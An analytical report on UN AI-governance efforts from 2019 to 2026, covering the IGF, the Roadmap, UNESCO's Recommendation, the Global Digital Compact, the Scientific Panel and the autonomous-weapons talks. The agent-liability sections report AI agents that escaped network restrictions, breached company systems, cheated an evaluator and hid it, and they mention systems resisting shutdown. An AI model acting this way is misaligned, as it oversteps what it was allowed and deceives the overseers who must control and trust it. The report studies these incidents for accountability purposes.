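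Something like the Policy Incubator may still appear. UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) reports that experts DESA convened in April 2026 suggested one-year trials of "policy labs", small groups that would write short papers on emerging issues. A lab could compare ways of auditing AI systems and suggest next steps. But the experts wanted the IGF to remain a non-negotiating forum, so governments and standards bodies would still have to adopt any standard.

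Nobody built the other two models. The IGF's dynamic coalitions resemble the issue networks of the Distributed Co-Governance Architecture, but the coalitions predate the Panel's report. Established standards bodies wrote the international AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, without needing any of the three models.

### A permanent forum without secure funding

The General Assembly wanted the IGF's secretariat to have "appropriate staffing and resources" and invited Guterres to propose, by the end of its 2025–26 session, a way to fund the forum sustainably. But the UN was short of money. Later in December 2025 it approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than in 2025, and cut staff posts by almost 19%, according to the IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

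The permanent IGF therefore still depends on donors. UN DESA reported in April 2026 that most of the money for the forum's staff, premises and activities would still come from outside the UN's regular budget. The experts at its meeting wanted to ask telecommunications and technology companies for more, which could revive the concern about corporate influence. CADE reported that ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, gave a one-time $1 million after the forum became permanent.

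The next annual meeting is due to be held in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December 2026 (APC, 2026). *The First Casualty*, an opinion article on the internet industry site CircleID, criticised budget-driven cuts to accessibility before the meeting, arguing that they exclude people with disabilities. The Panel gave inclusion as one of its main reasons for reforming digital cooperation, so such cuts would be a setback even though the forum is now permanent.

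### From Technology Envoy to a UN office

In his September 2018 strategy on new technologies, Guterres said that he might appoint a technology envoy once the Panel finished its work. The Panel suggested that an envoy could watch for emerging problems, coordinate the UN's own digital work, advise the Secretary-General and encourage compliance with agreed norms. It proposed no power to punish anyone, so the envoy would have had to encourage compliance through persuasion.

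Carvell reported that all the respondents to EuroDIG's consultation welcomed the idea of an envoy, and that some wanted the envoy to make IGF Plus a priority. In the Roadmap, Guterres promised to appoint one in 2021. He chose Hochschild that January, but within days the UN placed him on leave pending an internal investigation. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, a senior DESA official, ran the office until June 2022, when Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, the former co-head of the Panel's secretariat. The UN had no permanent envoy for more than a year while it was working out how to reform the IGF.

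In January 2025, the envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, under Gill. The UN General Assembly described its role as helping to coordinate digital cooperation across the UN and supporting the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement that member states adopted in 2024. This is close to the coordinating job the Panel had in mind, but the IGF's secretariat remains in DESA. Two parts of the UN Secretariat therefore share responsibility for digital cooperation and will have to work together to avoid the kind of overlap the Panel criticised.

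## What the UN did about AI after the report, 2019 to 2026

Fabrizio Hochschild's office, which coordinated the consultation on the three models, also ran the follow-up to Recommendation 3C. By 2026 the UN had published an advisory report on AI and set up a scientific panel and a global forum, while governments dealt with autonomous weapons in separate talks. None of this gave people the right to challenge an AI system's decision.

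### The roundtable on Recommendation 3C

One of the eight roundtables that followed the report was on recommendation 3C. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*, the governments of Finland and France led it together with UNESCO, the UN's data initiative Global Pulse, Hochschild's office and the institute itself, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Microsoft and OpenAI, which were both developing systems of the kind that 3C's audits would cover, also took part, according to Devex's *UN outlines plan to unite isolated digitalization efforts*.

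Daniel Stauffacher of ICT4Peace asked the group to study cases in which countries had already agreed on "smart regulations". His foundation had proposed to the Panel a UN-level body that would set principles for responsible research and coordinate their implementation. The foundation had also wanted governments to discuss autonomous cyber weapons and police use of autonomous weapons.

The roundtable's leaders recommended something more modest, a multi-stakeholder advisory body. It would help countries build the capacity to develop and use AI, make global discussions more representative, and harness AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. None of these tasks concerned explanations, audits or liability. One likely reason is that the UN's main advantage over the OECD or the IEEE was its universal membership. The Future of Life Institute described the UN as the one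 organisation where all countries can take part in a conversation about AI governance.

### What the Roadmap kept of 3C

Guterres issued his response on 11 June 2020, according to the page for the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. In the document itself, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), he reported that 3C had attracted hundreds of responses and reproduced its text in a footnote. He then named three remaining problems:

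- Developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums on AI.
- More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, with no common platform to bring them together.
- Governments needed more expertise to oversee AI and to use it for development.

Guterres specifically supported only one clause of 3C, the statement on life-and-death decisions, which he wrote matched his own call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He proposed no action on explanations and no audit or certification scheme. In a passage on surveillance technology, he mentioned people losing access to loans through discrimination, but the safeguards he called for there were against unlawful surveillance.

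Guterres promised to establish the advisory body, with members from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. A one-page summary, the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the body's tasks in almost the same words the roundtable's leaders had used, which is strong evidence that they shaped the proposal. The full Roadmap added that the body could exchange views on "standardization and compliance efforts", which was the closest Guterres came to the Panel's clause on audits.

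There was a practical argument for the change of emphasis. A regulator without technical staff cannot check a bank's mortgage software, however good the audit standard is, so building capacity can be a first step towards accountability. But a government can also use new expertise to attract AI companies or automate its own services, and Guterres did not ask governments to use any of it for audits or appeals.

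### The Advisory Body, three years late

Guterres formed the Advisory Body in October 2023, more than three years after promising it. The UN had no permanent technology envoy until Gill's appointment in June 2022, which probably delayed the work. But another 16 months passed before the body was formed, so the vacancy cannot be the whole explanation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI governance became a priority for many governments that had paid it little attention. Their interest probably influenced the timing more than the Roadmap did, although the idea came from the Roadmap.

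The body also differed from the one Guterres had described. Its 39 members took part in a personal capacity, and did not represent governments or companies. Their final report, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), was a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full. They made seven main proposals:

- an international scientific panel on AI
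- a regular policy dialogue between governments and other stakeholders
- an exchange to bring together organisations that write AI standards
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers
- a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power and skills
- a common framework for the use of data in AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The standards exchange could have supported the audits in 3C by helping auditors in different countries use comparable tests. The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency with inspection and enforcement powers, but did not recommend creating one at that stage. Like the Panel five years earlier, it preferred to coordinate existing institutions.

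### UNESCO's parallel text

UNESCO went much further on accountability when its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO had begun considering such a text before the Panel published its report, so 3C did not cause it. The two efforts were in contact, though, because UNESCO helped lead the roundtable.

The member states agreed that it should always be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. They called for audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers. They also agreed that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to request a review by a staff member with the power to correct it. This would give the self-employed mortgage applicant the route to appeal that the Panel discussed in chapter 3 but left out of Recommendation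 3C.

UNESCO's members took nearly the same position as the Panel on life-and-death decisions, and they did not limit it to weapons. But the Recommendation is not binding, so an applicant could rely on it in court only if her country had turned its provisions into law.

### From a "Global Commitment" to the Global Digital Compact

The Panel had suggested that member states adopt a "Global Commitment" for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. Their anniversary declaration instead made a general promise to improve digital cooperation and asked Guterres for proposals for responding to current and future challenges. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), he proposed a Global Digital Compact that would build on the Roadmap. These documents therefore link the Compact to the Panel's report, although it came four years later than the Panel had hoped.

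Guterres set out his ideas for the Compact in a 2023 policy brief. He listed AI governance among three areas where cooperation was urgently needed, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General issues policy brief for Global Digital Compact*. Organisations could submit their views, and the Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) cited the institute's role as the Roadmap's civil society champion for AI. Governments negotiated the final text and adopted it in September 2024.

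Member states promised in the Compact to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. In another passage, they applied human oversight to the whole life of a technology, from early design to withdrawal. This is broader than 3C, which holds humans accountable for the "use" of AI systems. The promise to promote transparency is also vaguer than 3C, because a government could claim to keep it without requiring anyone to explain a decision.

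| Part of 3C | Roadmap, 2020 | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Global Digital Compact, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of decisions | Quoted, with no action proposed | Access to reasons for decisions that affect people's rights | A general promise of transparency |
| Human accountability | Quoted, with no action proposed | Always attributable to a person or legal entity | A general promise, without naming who is responsible |
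| Audits and certification | Possible exchange of views on standards and compliance | Audits and impact assessments | Cooperation on AI standards |
| Life-and-death decisions | Supported, with reference to weapons | Not to be left to AI systems | No equivalent clause |

Member states' more concrete promises on AI in the Compact were to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, two of the Advisory Body's seven proposals.

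### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly established both bodies on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a meeting for all governments and other stakeholders. According to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*, member states launched it on 25 September 2025, while Guterres was seeking candidates for the Scientific Panel.

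The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Under this mandate, the panel could therefore report that audits miss serious faults, but it could not recommend that every country require better ones.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. According to the page for the report, its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well but could lose the chance to act while they wait for it. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts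 to shut them down. These findings create a difficulty for 3C, because an operator who cannot stop a system can still pay compensation but may be unable to prevent further harm.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Many of the proposed topics that the United Nations published beforehand came from the 2025 resolution. They included gaps in capacity, open-source AI, and the social and economic effects of AI. The programme also included time for ministers to set out national positions, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

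The outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, which committed nobody to new rules. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that AI could support development if countries weighed its risks and built capacity as well as access. Another was that divides in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. These conclusions resemble the concerns in the Roadmap.

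Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, put more emphasis on safety at a UN session on AI. According to a UN transcript, he asked whether the world was taking the same care with AI as with medicines, which can spend 10 to 15 years in trials and review. The comparison supports checks before release, whereas an explanation or an appeal helps only after a system has made a decision. However, no UN body can block an AI system the way drug regulators can refuse to approve a medicine.

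The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The Scientific Panel is preparing its next annual report for that meeting and plans further consultations and short briefs on urgent subjects in the meantime.

### The United States, China and developing countries

The United States has moved away from UN work on AI. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which member states adopted without a vote in March 2024. In September 2025, under a new administration, its representative told the Security Council that the country rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the Scientific Panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can make binding rules, so the American objection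 applies more to powers they might gain later than to those they have now.

China has supported a central role for the UN and emphasized development and national sovereignty. In July 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. A year later it proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Such a body could help countries that lack computing power and expertise, but it could also compete with the UN for their attention and give China more influence over the agenda.

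Many developing countries want both capacity and a say in the rules. The Global Dialogue gives every government a seat, which addresses the representation problem the Roadmap identified. But a seat gives a country little power over companies based elsewhere, so a small state may still have to accept whatever explanations and audits a foreign AI developer chooses to offer.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

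AI agents are systems that carry out a series of actions with little human involvement, so they fit the Panel's phrase "autonomous intelligent systems" better than most AI in use in 2019. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around restrictions on their network access and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

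OpenAI developed the agents, chose their training data and decided to run them, so one company filled all three roles that the Panel listed as possibly liable. This makes it easier to identify who should be held accountable than in the mortgage example. But the agents were in training and testing, and 3C makes humans accountable only for the "use" of a system. If "use" starts when a company releases a product, 3C would not cover the incident. The Compact would cover it, because its wording applies to the whole life of a technology.

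Responsibility becomes harder to divide once customers use AI agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user might all share the blame. The Panel's list did not include users, who seldom gave AI systems such tasks in 2019.

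Identifying the responsible company also doesn't settle whether it must pay. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, the injured party must show that the company was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider the technology socially useful. By contrast, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) calls for treating advanced AI like blasting with explosives and other ultrahazardous activities, to which courts often apply strict liability.

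Other lawyers see gaps in current law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposed three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, found the gaps especially serious for developers of AI models. But existing law still has some force. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that a court could infer fault from the circumstances without examining the system's inner workings, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. By August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

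Accountability also depends on someone noticing what an agent has done. According to a Reuters report cited by Porcaro, OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the breach until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that OpenAI later disclosed the events to the public and to the European Union's AI regulators. An independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, was close to the outside scrutiny in 3C but took place after the damage.

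### The Scientific Panel's brief and its critics

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*. The panel defined "loss of control" as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could control more capable agents. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal having done so.

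This weakens two clauses of 3C. An agent that conceals its actions may give a false explanation, and an auditor who relies on its behaviour during a test may reach the wrong conclusion. The Scientific Panel pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in fields such as aviation and medicine, but warned that these might not be enough for more capable agents. It added that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. That is a good argument for international reporting, but the Scientific Panel listed only options, in keeping with its mandate.

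Tucker, Dignum (a former member of the Advisory Body) and Ericson argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the brief treated a corporate failure as a technical mystery. They wrote that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that saying "agent activity caused" a failure shifted blame from the company to the model. They thought liability for corporate misconduct was already sufficient reason to act. The Scientific Panel had discussed civil liability in the brief, but saw "difficult questions about causation" and about what counts as reasonable care.

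The criticism is strongest when it concerns the brief's emphasis. A company decides what access its agents have and how closely to watch them, so an agent's unexpected behaviour does not excuse the company. But the Scientific Panel said in the brief that such behaviour follows from corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment. Technical research also matters for liability, because a court needs to know which precautions work to decide whether a company took reasonable care.

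Tucker and colleagues also objected to the Scientific Panel's "structural opacity" and asked why it had chosen this incident for its first brief. The UN's safeguards include requiring members to disclose conflicts of interest, which matters for a body that assesses AI companies. In the press release for the brief, two weeks before the critics' article, the Scientific Panel stated that its findings did not need UN approval and that its secretariat, which Gill coordinates, did not direct its scientific work. That independence gives some protection against interference by UN officials, but the statement does not explain how members choose their subjects or handle the conflicts they disclose.

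### Life-and-death decisions and the weapons talks

The Scientific Panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, so different negotiators took up the clause of 3C that Guterres had supported most clearly. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, in the expert group that Gill once chaired. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects.

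In July 2023 Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. The proposal was more precise than Recommendation 3C, but it would not cover civilian uses such as hospital software.

Large majorities in the General Assembly have supported further work on autonomous weapons. In its disarmament committee, 164 countries voted for a resolution on them in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but opposed the one in 2025. The votes show broad concern, but the resolutions are not binding, and a country can support talks without accepting a ban on weapons it wants to develop.

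The expert group in Geneva had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of an agreement. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that almost all the others support. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could then agree on stronger rules, but those rules would not bind the military powers that stayed out.
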